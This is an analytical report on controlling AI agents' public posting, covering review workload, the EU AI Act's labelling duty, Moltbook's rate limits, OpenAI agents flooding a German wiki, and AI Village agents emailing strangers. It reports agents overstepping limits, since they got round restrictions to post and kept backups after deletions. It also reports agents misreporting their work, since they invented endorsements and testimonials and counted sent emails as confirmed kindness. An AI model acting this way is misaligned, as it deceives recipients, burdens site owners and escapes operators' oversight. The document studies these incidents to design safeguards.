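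A classifier would still be useful during the unsupervised work, because an agent may publish unexpectedly. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### How many posts one person can review

The reviewer's workload is the number of posts per day multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Take the hypothetical Moltbook agent that posts 216 comments a day, and suppose that a reviewer needs five minutes to read a comment, look at the thread it answers and check its main claim:

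216 × 5 = 1,080 minutes, or 18 hours a day

Reviewing all of the agent's posts takes 126 hours a week. If one person can read carefully for 30 hours a week, the agent needs more than four full-time reviewers.

An operator can also work out the rate limit from the time available for review. One person with an hour a day can review 12 comments at five minutes each, so the agent's rate limit should be 12 a day. Without that limit, 204 unread drafts would pile up every day, and the reviewer would be under pressure to approve them in bulk. The software should stop the agent from drafting when the queue is full. It should also discard old drafts, because a reply to a conversation that ended last week is rarely worth posting.

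A reviewer could instead read faster, finishing all 216 comments in 72 minutes at 20 seconds each. Twenty seconds is enough to notice an insult or a phone number, but not to check whether a medical claim is true. Fast review can be adequate for an agent that chats about films, as long as the operator doesn't treat it as fact-checking.

An operator can measure a reviewer's attention using the method from Anthropic's experiment. The operator adds a few invented bad posts to the queue, uses software to prevent them from going out, and counts how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer misses most of them, the operator should cut the number of posts or add another control.

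### Human review under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human review can also determine whether a post needs an AI label. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer (the person or organisation using the AI system) to disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, exempts text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

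The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed several other deadlines in the Act but not this one, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Within Article 50, the law delayed only the requirement that providers of AI systems add machine-readable marks to generated content. Providers with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

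Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. A draft that an agent wrote before August still needs a label or a qualifying review if an operator publishes it now.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain, with examples, what does and does not qualify. They are not binding but are meant to guide the national authorities that enforce the rules. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

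| What happens before publication | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A public official approves an AI-written safety warning, and the official's agency takes responsibility | Yes |
| Compliance professionals review a listed company's AI-written sustainability report | Yes |
| A second AI system reviews an article, and a person checks only the grammar | No |
| The publisher has an editorial policy, but nobody examines the text | No |
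| An AI system makes substantive changes after a person has signed off | No |

An operator who clicks "approve" after a quick glance therefore can't use the exception. A gate that freezes the text at approval, as OpenClaw's does, prevents the problem in the last row.

Proper review takes a lot of time at an agent's pace. If checking the facts took 15 minutes per post, 216 posts a day would need 54 hours of work. Many forum comments would fall outside the rule because they don't inform anyone about a matter of public interest, but the Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate.

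An operator who doesn't have the resources to review a post may still publish it with a clear label. Claude's Corner, for example, has little need for the exception for reviewed posts if each essay tells readers at the start that an AI model wrote it. The rule doesn't cover private correspondence or internal company posts, because they don't count as published, so it would not have applied to the answer on Meta's forum.

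The exception also requires someone to take ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission says the public should be able to find that person's or organisation's name and contact details easily. This could help people harmed by a post, such as the software maintainer an agent attacked in an unreviewed blog post, find out whom to ask for a correction. However, Article 50(4) doesn't require an operator who labels a post as AI-generated to name anyone, so the target of a labelled post may still have nobody to contact.

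## Posting limits on Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, changed its posting rules several times in early 2026 while researchers were copying its posts. Their records can be used to compare the announced limits with what the agents actually did.

Moltbook opened on January 27, 2026, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Tunguz (2026), who crawled the forum during its first week, reported that daily posts rose from 42 to 36,905 in 72 hours. Meta bought the site in March. By March 29 the site reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, and researchers were still collecting new posts after June, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

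### The written limits

An owner signs an agent up to Moltbook by sending it a link to skill.md, a file of instructions on the forum's website. One instruction is to fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, on a schedule and carry out its steps. Moltbook could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing that second file.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from January 30 to March 5 and found six changes, five of which affected how much agents could or should post.

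| Date in 2026 | Change in the instructions |
|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart |
| February 5 | Agents check the forum every 30 minutes instead of every four hours |
| February 8 | New agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and create 1 community in their first 24 hours |
| February 25 | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes visible |
| About March 1 | Agents should not post "just because it's been a while" |

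The sixth change, on February 14, was a category block on cryptocurrency promotion in the forum's main community.

These changes don't include Moltbook's best-known limit, one post every 30 minutes, which may be older than the first archived copy. Moltbook also limited programs to about 100 requests of any kind per minute.

The February 5 change worked against the posting limits because it made agents return to Moltbook eight times as often. The number of posts grew faster than the number of comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%.

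### How a rate limit works

A common design is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and refills at a rate r. Every post uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the server rejects the post or makes it wait. The account starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more in time t, so the number of posts in that time can't exceed

b + rt

Suppose the bucket holds five tokens and gains two an hour. An agent that has been quiet for a while can post five times at once, but then has to wait half an hour for each further post. It can make at most 7 posts in any hour and 53 in any day.

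A fixed window is simpler. The server counts an account's posts and resets the count at a set time, such as midnight. With a limit of 48 posts a day, an agent could make 48 just before midnight and 48 just after, so 96 could appear within a minute.

A minimum gap requires a set time between posts. It prevents bursts completely and is equivalent to a token bucket that holds only one token. But an agent with two useful replies has to delay one, even if it has posted nothing all week.

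All three designs in the table allow 48 posts a day in the long run.

| Design | Most posts in any minute | In any hour | In any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, 5 tokens, 2 more an hour | 5 | 7 | 53 |
| Fixed window, 48 a day | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Minimum gap of 30 minutes | 1 | 3 | 49 |

The last row includes a post at the very start of the period, which is why it shows 49 and not 48.

Moltbook required agents to wait 20 seconds between comments and limited them to 100 comments a day. An agent commenting as fast as possible would reach the daily limit in 33 minutes and then have to wait until its allowance returned. Without the daily limit, it could have posted 4,320 comments a day.

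The server must check and update the count in a single step. If it reads the count first and then updates it, two posts that arrive together can both pass when only one should. Agents can send posts almost simultaneously. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart.

### Authors above the limit

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,497 posts by 34,905 authors from the forum's first 12 days for *The Moltbook Files*. Most authors wrote fewer than ten posts, but the most prolific wrote about 5,000. The limit of one post every 30 minutes allows 576 posts in 12 days, so that author posted almost nine times as many as allowed.

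A single burst may explain much of that total. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports two coordinated spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Neither work links the campaigns to the prolific author. If Moltbook had enforced the 30-minute limit on every account, a burst of that size would have required about 5,000 accounts, and even the limit of 100 requests a minute would have required 50.

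Brach and colleagues also report that 14,122 authors, or about 40%, exceeded 10 posts an hour. They don't explain how they calculated the rate, but it can't be an average over the whole 12 days. At 10 posts an hour, each author would have written 2,880 posts, for a total of more than 40 million, about 175 times the number in the dataset.

The figure seems unlikely to describe each author's busiest hour, because all 14,122 authors would then need more than ten posts. Tunguz found that only 6.9% of 24,144 authors had written ten or more by February 2. His crawl covered 100 communities and probably missed some posts, but the share would still have had to increase about sixfold in five days.

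A more plausible method is to divide an author's number of posts by the time between the first and the last. Two posts five minutes apart would then give a rate of 24 posts an hour. For an author with one post, that time is zero, and a program that replaces zero with a very small number would give an enormous rate. About 45% of the authors in Tunguz's sample had only one post, so this substitution alone could produce a figure near 40%.

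The 14,122 figure is therefore weak evidence that so many authors broke the limit. The author with 5,000 posts is much better evidence, because that total exceeds the limit of 576 however the rate is calculated.

### When Moltbook enforced its limits

A posting limit in an instruction file restrains an agent only if the agent follows it or the server enforces it. Li (2026) wrote in *The Moltbook Illusion* that, at the time of a security breach at the end of January, Moltbook had no rate limits to stop a single operator "posting thousands of times per minute". Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of the 405,707 comments he studied, an average of about 32,000 each. At 100 comments a day, an account would need almost 11 months to write that many.

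The comment limit appeared in the instructions on January 31. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no visible effect and suggest that a wave of new agents hid it. Moltbook may also have enforced the limit inconsistently. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on the busiest day between February 4 and 6, which would require at least 22,000 agents at the limit of 100 comments each. Brach and colleagues found only 16,419 agents that commented at all in the first 12 days. The comparison is rough because their crawl found about 2.2 million comments over all 12 days and evidently missed many, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a strict limit.

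The agent eudaemon_0 is a less certain case. It joined on January 29 and made 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days. It posted once every 51 minutes on average, which is within the limit, but 48% of its comments came less than five seconds after the previous one. A minimum gap of 20 seconds between comments would have prevented these. If the eleven days were consecutive, the daily limit would have allowed at most 900 comments from January 31 onwards. To stay within it, the agent would have had to make the other 5,300 or so in its first two days, which was possible at the speeds it reached on January 30.

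The rule for new accounts seems to have had a clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the average number of actions on a new agent's first day fell from 33 before February 8 to four afterwards, and they credit the new caps with this 88% drop. The explanation may be more complicated, because average first-day posts barely changed, falling from 3.78 to 3.57, and an average above three should be impossible if nobody can make more than three posts. Some agents may have registered before the day they first posted, but the cap evidently did not hold for everyone.

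Almost all of the fall came from other actions, mainly comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments can't by itself explain an average that low. The number of new agents nearly tripled in the same week, and on February 11 and 12 the whole forum switched from commenting to mass posting, with up to 148,897 new posts a day and fewer than 10,000 comments. Many of the new agents were probably programs built to post and never comment.

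By spring the limits were real, since they blocked posts from the agents that Wilson and colleagues ran.

### One owner with many accounts

A per-account limit restrains an operator only if accounts are hard to get. With nine accounts, the prolific author in the Brach dataset could have published 5,000 posts in 12 days without breaking the 30-minute rule.

At the end of January, Moltbook had no rate limit on registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's report on its investigation. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. At 48 posts a day per agent, an owner with 88 agents could publish 4,224 posts a day within the rules.

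The typical owner probably had fewer agents than the average. Neowin reported that more than 400,000 accounts were created through the registration flaw. If one person made all of them, the other owners averaged about 65 agents, and a few more mass registrations could account for most of the rest.

Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook had left its database open. A key in the website's code gave any visitor access to the database, and Moltbook had not set up the rules that should have restricted the key. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz's researchers could read the agents' API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. They could also change existing posts, and did so once as a test.

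This breach undermined rate limits in two ways. Someone with the stolen keys could have published 1.5 million posts, one from each account, without exceeding any account's limit. Someone writing directly to the database would probably have bypassed the limits, because software usually applies them at the API. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, and Moltbook blocked write access within three hours. The forum then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key before reopening on February 3, according to Li.

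Moltbook tries to prevent multiple accounts by limiting each person to one agent. The agent signs up and sends its owner a link, and the owner posts on X to prove ownership. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, found that 99.99% had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

That conclusion goes too far, because a person with 50 X accounts would appear in the data as 50 owners with one agent each. About 71% of the linked X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. Many of these may belong to ordinary people who opened an X account just to register an agent, but a bot farm would look the same. Li, by contrast, considered the four accounts that wrote 32% of comments a bot farm because they posted in coordination, about 12 seconds apart. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports of agents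 creating other agents that could pass the ownership check.

The gap between 88 agents per owner and one also reflects what each group counted. Wiz counted every registration, including accounts that never posted, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted profiles with a linked owner. Only about 121,000 accounts wrote a post in the forum's first 40 days, so most of the 1.5 million registrations were idle, though someone could still use them to flood the forum with posts.

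A platform can limit registrations as well as posts, and can apply one shared limit to accounts that use the same email address, payment card or network connection. Each of these limits has drawbacks. For example, a limit by network connection would restrict a university where many people run agents, but an operator could avoid it by using residential proxies. Account names alone are a poor basis for a limit because agents can use many of them. The agents on DseWiki reportedly used about 3,700.

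An operator knows which agents it runs, so it can keep a single count of posts for all of them across every site they use.

### What the puzzle added

Unlike a rate limit, Moltbook's arithmetic puzzle adds a little work to each post and stops simple scripts that can send text but can't read a distorted question. It doesn't prove that the sender is an autonomous agent. 10a Labs points out that a person can solve the puzzle by hand or pass it to a language model, then post through the API. The puzzle can also stop genuine agents. Moltbook briefly suspended one, eudaemon_0, for failing a challenge.

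The puzzle was added to the instructions on February 25, but some kind of check was probably already running, because 60% of the previous week's posts had the status "verified". In the week after the change, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that verification had not reduced spam.

Their figures also allow a more favourable reading, in which the puzzle hid most of the extra posts from ordinary readers. The share of posts that passed verification fell to 27.6%, and another 66.8% were pending, so ordinary readers could not see them. Verified posts therefore rose by 19%, from about 7,300 a day to 8,700, while submissions rose by 160%. The published figures don't show how many of the verified posts were spam, so it is unclear whether readers saw less of it.

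Moltbook also loosened its rules on following other agents that day, so the puzzle was not the only change that could have affected the volume of posts.

### What a rate limit can and cannot prevent

A rate limit works best against flooding. Ten accounts wrote 141,258 of the comments and posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified as toxic, manipulative or malicious, about a fifth of the total. Under limits of 100 comments and 48 posts a day, each account could have published at most 5,920 items in the 40 days they studied. Strictly enforcing these limits would have blocked at least 58% of the ten accounts' harmful output without anyone reviewing content. The reduction would have been smaller if the people behind those accounts had opened more accounts.

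Limits also reduce the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed. If an agent goes wrong just as its operator goes to bed, it can make at most b + 8r bad posts in the next eight hours, with r measured per hour. A bucket of five tokens that gains two an hour would allow 21 posts, which an operator can correct or apologise for in a morning. An agent commenting as often as eudaemon_0 did, about once every two and a half minutes, would make 192 comments in the same eight hours.

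Asking agents to post less can work too. Around March 1, Moltbook told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts then fell by 48%. The new rule was only a sentence in an instruction file, although Zerhoudi and colleagues present the drop as evidence that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. They had only four days of data after the change, and an instruction has no effect on a spammer whose program never reads it.

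Even the strictest rate limit can let a harmful post through, because a token bucket must hold at least one token for the agent to post at all. The "hit piece" on Scott Shambaugh could have passed a limit of one post a month. Lowering the limit makes such a post less likely only by reducing how many posts the agent publishes. If one post in 1,000 is seriously harmful, an agent that posts 48 times a day will publish one about every three weeks, and an agent that posts 12 times a day will publish one about every 12 weeks.

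Unlike early-post review, Moltbook's stricter limits for new accounts end after 24 hours whether or not anyone has read the agent's posts. An agent could register, wait a day and start posting with the full allowance. A platform could instead keep the low limit until a person has checked a certain number of posts.

Operators should set their own limit below the platform's and set up an alert for when an agent reaches it. An agent that normally posts three times a day and suddenly reaches a limit of 12 may have found a busy discussion or be repeating a mistake. The limit blocks further posts while a person checks the cause.

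## Thousands of unplanned posts on a German wiki

Moltbook's limits applied to agents whose owners wanted them to post. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended only to read the web found ways around that restriction and posted on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

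DseWiki dates from 2001. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the server space and software for it and for five other wikis that the agents used. Someone else runs DseWiki, and neither of them had any connection with OpenAI's tests.

### A month of edits

The agents were answering research questions under time pressure. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, OpenAI gave later groups the same questions as earlier ones, so an answer left on the wiki saved the next group from searching for it.

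Their first successful edit came on May 24. A moderator noticed the pages and began removing them on June 2, according to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), which is drawn from the researchers' report. Activity rose sharply on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on June 21, browsing as a person would. The editing stopped the next day, except for a final burst on July 1 and 2.

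Published totals differ mainly because they cover different things. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts on six wikis, roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki, while their released dataset contains 13,403 edits to DseWiki. All the conclusions below would also hold with the smaller figure.

From May 24 to June 22 is 30 days, which gives a daily average of

17,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 570 posts

The edits were concentrated in the final week of the month, which averaged nearly 1,900 a day, up from about 170 a day over the previous 23 days.

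### Cleaning up by hand

A moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks. At best he removed about 100 a day while the agents added about 400, so the backlog grew by about 300 a day. The agents created about 4,584 pages, compared with the 2,640 that people had created over 25 years. Deleting them all at 100 a day would take 46 evenings. Deleting faster might not have cleared the backlog either, because some agents responded to deletions by making backup copies.

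The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone had to restore it.

On September 4, more than ten weeks after the flood had stopped, Leitner posted a notice that editing now requires a password-protected account, which he provides on request. The change ended a quarter of a century of open editing, and it can only prevent another flood. Anyone who wants to correct a typo on DseWiki now has to write to Leitner first, and most people probably won't bother on a site that gets about two edits a year.

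### Fewer than five posts per name

A limit on each account would have done little here:

17,000 ÷ 3,700 ≈ 4.6 posts per name in the whole month

At most about 283 of the 3,700 names on DseWiki, or 8%, could have reached 48 posts, the number Moltbook allows in one day. Each name has at least one of the 17,000 posts, so the maximum is (17,000 − 3,700) ÷ 47. Reaching that maximum would require every other name to have exactly one post, so the true share was probably far smaller.

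Moltbook's first-day cap of three posts would have affected more names, but agents using 3,700 names could still have published 11,100 posts in a day. They could also have invented more names, because the wiki did not require a password.

### Counting by network or by site

Three other counts would have been far from normal.

| What is counted | Agents' total | Usual level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
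| Posts from one network | About 16,700 from Microsoft Azure | Close to zero | Many unrelated customers share a network |
| All posts on the site | About 17,000 | One every six months | A cap also shuts out people |
| The operator's outgoing posts | About 18,000 on six wikis | Zero, as OpenAI intended | The operator has to recognise a post |

About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. If DseWiki had accepted only ten edits a day from any one hosting company, Azure could have supplied at most 300 in the 30 days. Adding the roughly 255 edits from elsewhere gives a total of about 555. The limit would have blocked 97% of the edits without any human review.

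The limit has to cover the whole hosting company, because Azure rents out a vast number of addresses and agents could spread their posts across them as easily as they did across names. On a large site, the limit would also block useful bots that run on Azure, and agents can get around it by using residential proxies.

The network also doesn't show whom to contact, because Azure has many customers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can type such a name. A moderator in early June could reasonably suspect OpenAI but had no good way to confirm it.

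Counting every edit on the site is simpler. During the flood, edits arrived on average about 100,000 times as fast as usual. An alarm set at 20 edits in a day, as many as the wiki had received in a decade, would have gone off within three hours even at the slower pace of the first weeks.

An alarm alone would have changed little, though. The moderator knew about the problem by June 2, two weeks before most of the edits arrived, but had no quick way to stop them. The site needed an automatic cap, for example one that held every edit after the twentieth each day until a person approved it. No more than 600 edits could then have appeared in the month without approval.

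The disadvantage is that the agents would have used up the day's allowance within minutes, and a human visitor would then have had to wait for approval too. That delay would have done little harm on DseWiki. On a busy wiki, a site-wide cap would let anyone halt normal editing by flooding the site with posts.

### What only the operator can add up

DseWiki received an unusually large number of posts. Fortune reported that a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki got close to 30 edits between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, most of which had only a handful of posts. Some of those findings lack independent confirmation. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the DseWiki activity, said her group had credible evidence for 23 further sites.

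No sensibly set alarm on the chemistry wiki would have gone off at 30 edits in two or three months, because a class of students could make that many in an afternoon. The pattern shows only when someone adds up the posts from all the sites, and the operator is best placed to do that.

If agents should not publish at all, a single post is enough to justify an alarm. But an operator confident that its agents can't write to the web has little reason to count their posts. Even if it does, a counter that uses the same definition of a post as the faulty block will miss the same posts and report zero.

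The operator therefore also needs a count that doesn't depend on recognising posts, such as the number of requests to each site. OpenAI's agents were looking up figures like American wages and education statistics, so a dormant German programming wiki would have stood out to anyone reviewing a list of the sites they contacted most often. The list would also have included Vanderbilt University, where agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times.

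eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) advises companies to control outbound traffic and to test whether tools approved for one purpose can also be used to write. The test matters most when the operator believes writing is impossible. An operator can set up a few old-fashioned websites, ask an agent to leave a message on them, and check whether anything changes.

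Operators whose agents do publish need a threshold above zero. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents that each average three posts a day, or 300 in total. If the posts are independent, the daily total typically varies by about 17 (the square root of 300), and an alarm at 350 would go off by chance only about once a year. Totals from agents that run on the same model and react to the same news will vary more, so the operator should check the threshold against a few weeks of real totals.

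If all 100 agents start making one extra post a day, the total rises to 400 and sets off the alarm, although no single agent's change is noticeable. If one agent malfunctions and makes 40 extra posts, the total reaches only 340 and the alarm stays off. The operator needs a count for each agent to catch the single fault and a count for the whole fleet to catch an increase spread across many agents.

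Those records also help investigators after an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep specified information about their agents and give it to incident investigators on request. Outside researchers had to reconstruct the deleted pages from DseWiki's edit history. Without that history, the moderator's deletions would have removed much of the public evidence.

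### How the site's host found out

The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, published their report on September 4. The same day, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The visits on June 21 suggest that somebody at the company may have known two and a half months before the report.

OpenAI said on September 5 that it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared", according to the statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had traditionally reported misalignment in research publications. But it had handled its agents' July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a security incident and disclosed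 it publicly the next day.

The distinction has some logic, since the agents did not break into DseWiki. Reuters described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. But a classification based on security leaves out the person who has to delete the spam. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Leitner said on September 9 that OpenAI had still not been in touch.

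A week later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary. Nolan reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

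A report to a regulator helps a moderator only if someone passes it on. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that the Wikimedia Foundation also discovered the agents on its own wikis without being told by OpenAI. The Foundation at least has staff who can investigate unusual traffic.

### Who should supply the limit

DseWiki's owners arguably took a risk by leaving it open. Spam is an old problem on public wikis, and a cap on daily edits is not hard to program. Some operators will always be careless or hostile, and a site's own limit may be the only protection against them.

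That is a good reason to build limits into wiki software and hosting services, where one person's work protects many sites. Leitner could set a cap for all the wikis he hosts, and wiki software could close editing automatically when a quiet site gets more edits in a day than in the previous year. The same reason doesn't justify expecting each volunteer to set limits. Reuters contacted the owners of several other affected sites, including the chemistry teacher and two Polish tech workers with personal websites, and none replied. Some may not have looked at their sites in years.

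OpenAI was in a much better position because it chose the tasks, ran the agents, controlled their internet access, and could have applied one limit to all of them at once. Leitner told Reuters that responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind" the machine, and he did not blame the AI for doing what people had built it to do.

Whoever is responsible for the limit should also be responsible for the clean-up. With a log of the sites its agents contacted, OpenAI would have known which site owners to warn. It could have sent DseWiki's moderator a short email in June saying who was filling the wiki and whom to ask to stop it, and offered to help delete the pages.

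## Unsolicited emails from the AI Village

Sage, an American nonprofit, deliberately gives its agents email accounts, whereas OpenAI never meant its agents to write to DseWiki. In late 2025, Sage's agents emailed hundreds of strangers. Most of the messages were friendly, and the dispute that followed was about whether an agent should contact someone who has not agreed to hear from it.

### Real accounts and open-ended goals

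Sage started the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents running for two hours each weekday. By December there were ten, built on models from several companies. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account with Gmail, and they share a group chat. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that Sage usually sets a new goal on a Monday and then rarely intervenes. The project has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

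Sage wants to see what ordinary benchmarks miss, such as how an agent behaves when it gets stuck or has to deal with people. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, both of which required contacting people.

### About 300 emails in two weeks

On October 20, 2025, Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty. They built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, but Reddit blocked their attempts to advertise it. They then emailed more than 50 organisations in a day, according to *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (AI Digest, 2025), a log on Sage's website. In November, when their goal was to create a popular puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

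Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, though she gives no exact count. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Sage's post first described all 300 as sent but now calls them attempts.

Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, turned down two of the agents separately. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that the reply still counted as "social proof". Dozens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 was falsely telling other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally". Claude Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the supposed endorsement.

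The puzzle-game emails were mostly accurate at first. Tekofsky found that the agents typically wrote five to ten of them before inventing users and testimonials, although Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start. A reviewer who checked only each agent's first five emails could have passed most of the agents.

### The email to Rob Pike

On December 22, Sage asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could in a week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, but the agents instead checked whether Gmail had sent the message. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), by Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts but only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. A Claude model wrote that summary, and Sage warns that it may contain mistakes.

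One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from transcripts that the Village's website loads into a visitor's browser. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, left a note at the end of each work session.

| Time on December 25 (UTC) | State of the email |
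|---|---|
| 18:37 | Opus has found Pike's address and entered it |
| 18:39 | Opus has typed the subject line |
| 18:42 | Opus has typed the body but not pressed "send" |
| 18:43 | Opus has sent the email and checked that its "Sent" folder grew from 58 messages to 59 |

Opus got the address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Three sessions ended with the draft unfinished or unsent, but no person or software checked it at any of those points.

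The email praised Pike's work politely and accurately. He responded on Bluesky with a string of obscenities, writing that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry and attacking the AI industry for damaging the planet and society. He was particularly angry that a machine built at such expense had thanked him for "striving for simpler software".

Two other programmers complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked Opus to tell the whole Village. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The summary dates these complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day, but Opus did not email van Rossum until 18:28, so the agents probably read them on December 26.

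### Should a person approve every first contact?

Willison thought that Sage's November post had missed the point by focusing on the agents' mistakes. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without human review. He believes that taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision", which would mean that a person has to decide to send even an accurate email.

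Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied that agents need accounts if Sage is to learn how well they can run a shop or organise an event. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little time. But Pike reacted strongly, and other people reacted more negatively than Sage had predicted, so Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done so during the poverty campaign.

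Sage has a good reason for using real accounts, and a complete ban on contacting people would rule out much of what it wants to study. But Willison was asking for review, which would still let an agent write to a venue about a booking. Review would make the research results depend partly on which messages people approve. That drawback seems acceptable when the alternative is to enrol strangers in an experiment without asking them.

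Willison at first thought Sage should just disable the email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere, so Sage would need an instruction as well. Agents may not need a webmail provider either. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces two emails to Schneier from senders who described themselves as autonomous agents, and one sender claimed to have set up its own mail server. Schneier accepted that a person might have been behind the emails.

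### Who pays for a friendly email

Binksmith was probably right about the time. If all 157 acts were emails and each took a minute to read, the recipients lost about two and a half hours in total. But they got nothing from the experiment and had no chance to decline beforehand. Pike's address was visible because he had contributed code, which didn't imply that he wanted admiring emails from an AI.

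Opus's email ended with a notice that conversations with the agent are published online by default, so if Pike had replied to ask it to stop, his reply might have appeared on a public website.

Many people are pleased to get an unsolicited thank-you letter from another person, partly because someone chose to spend an evening writing it. A reader can't assume that about an agent that sends one every 15 minutes. Opus also signed with its model name, so some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

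The burden on recipients also grows with the number of operators. The agents tended to choose famous people, including Linus Torvalds and Geoffrey Hinton, and other operators' agents would probably choose many of the same names. If 1,000 operators ran the same experiment and each one's agents sent Pike only one email, he would need nearly 17 hours to read them all at a minute each.

### What Sage changed

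The new instruction took effect on December 26, and the agents stopped their email campaigns. They switched to preparing code contributions for other people's projects. Binksmith added a second instruction 37 minutes after the first, this one against pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on GitHub.

The agents kept finding other ways to reach people. In March 2026, Sage asked them to meet AI agents outside the Village. Within half an hour they had opened more than 20 "outreach issues" on outside projects, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), though some of the issues they reported turned out not to exist. The goal was to meet agents, but GitHub issues usually reach the people who maintain the project. In April, an account called Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted updates about the Village's charity fundraiser on the Effective Altruism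 Forum, whose readers are mostly people.

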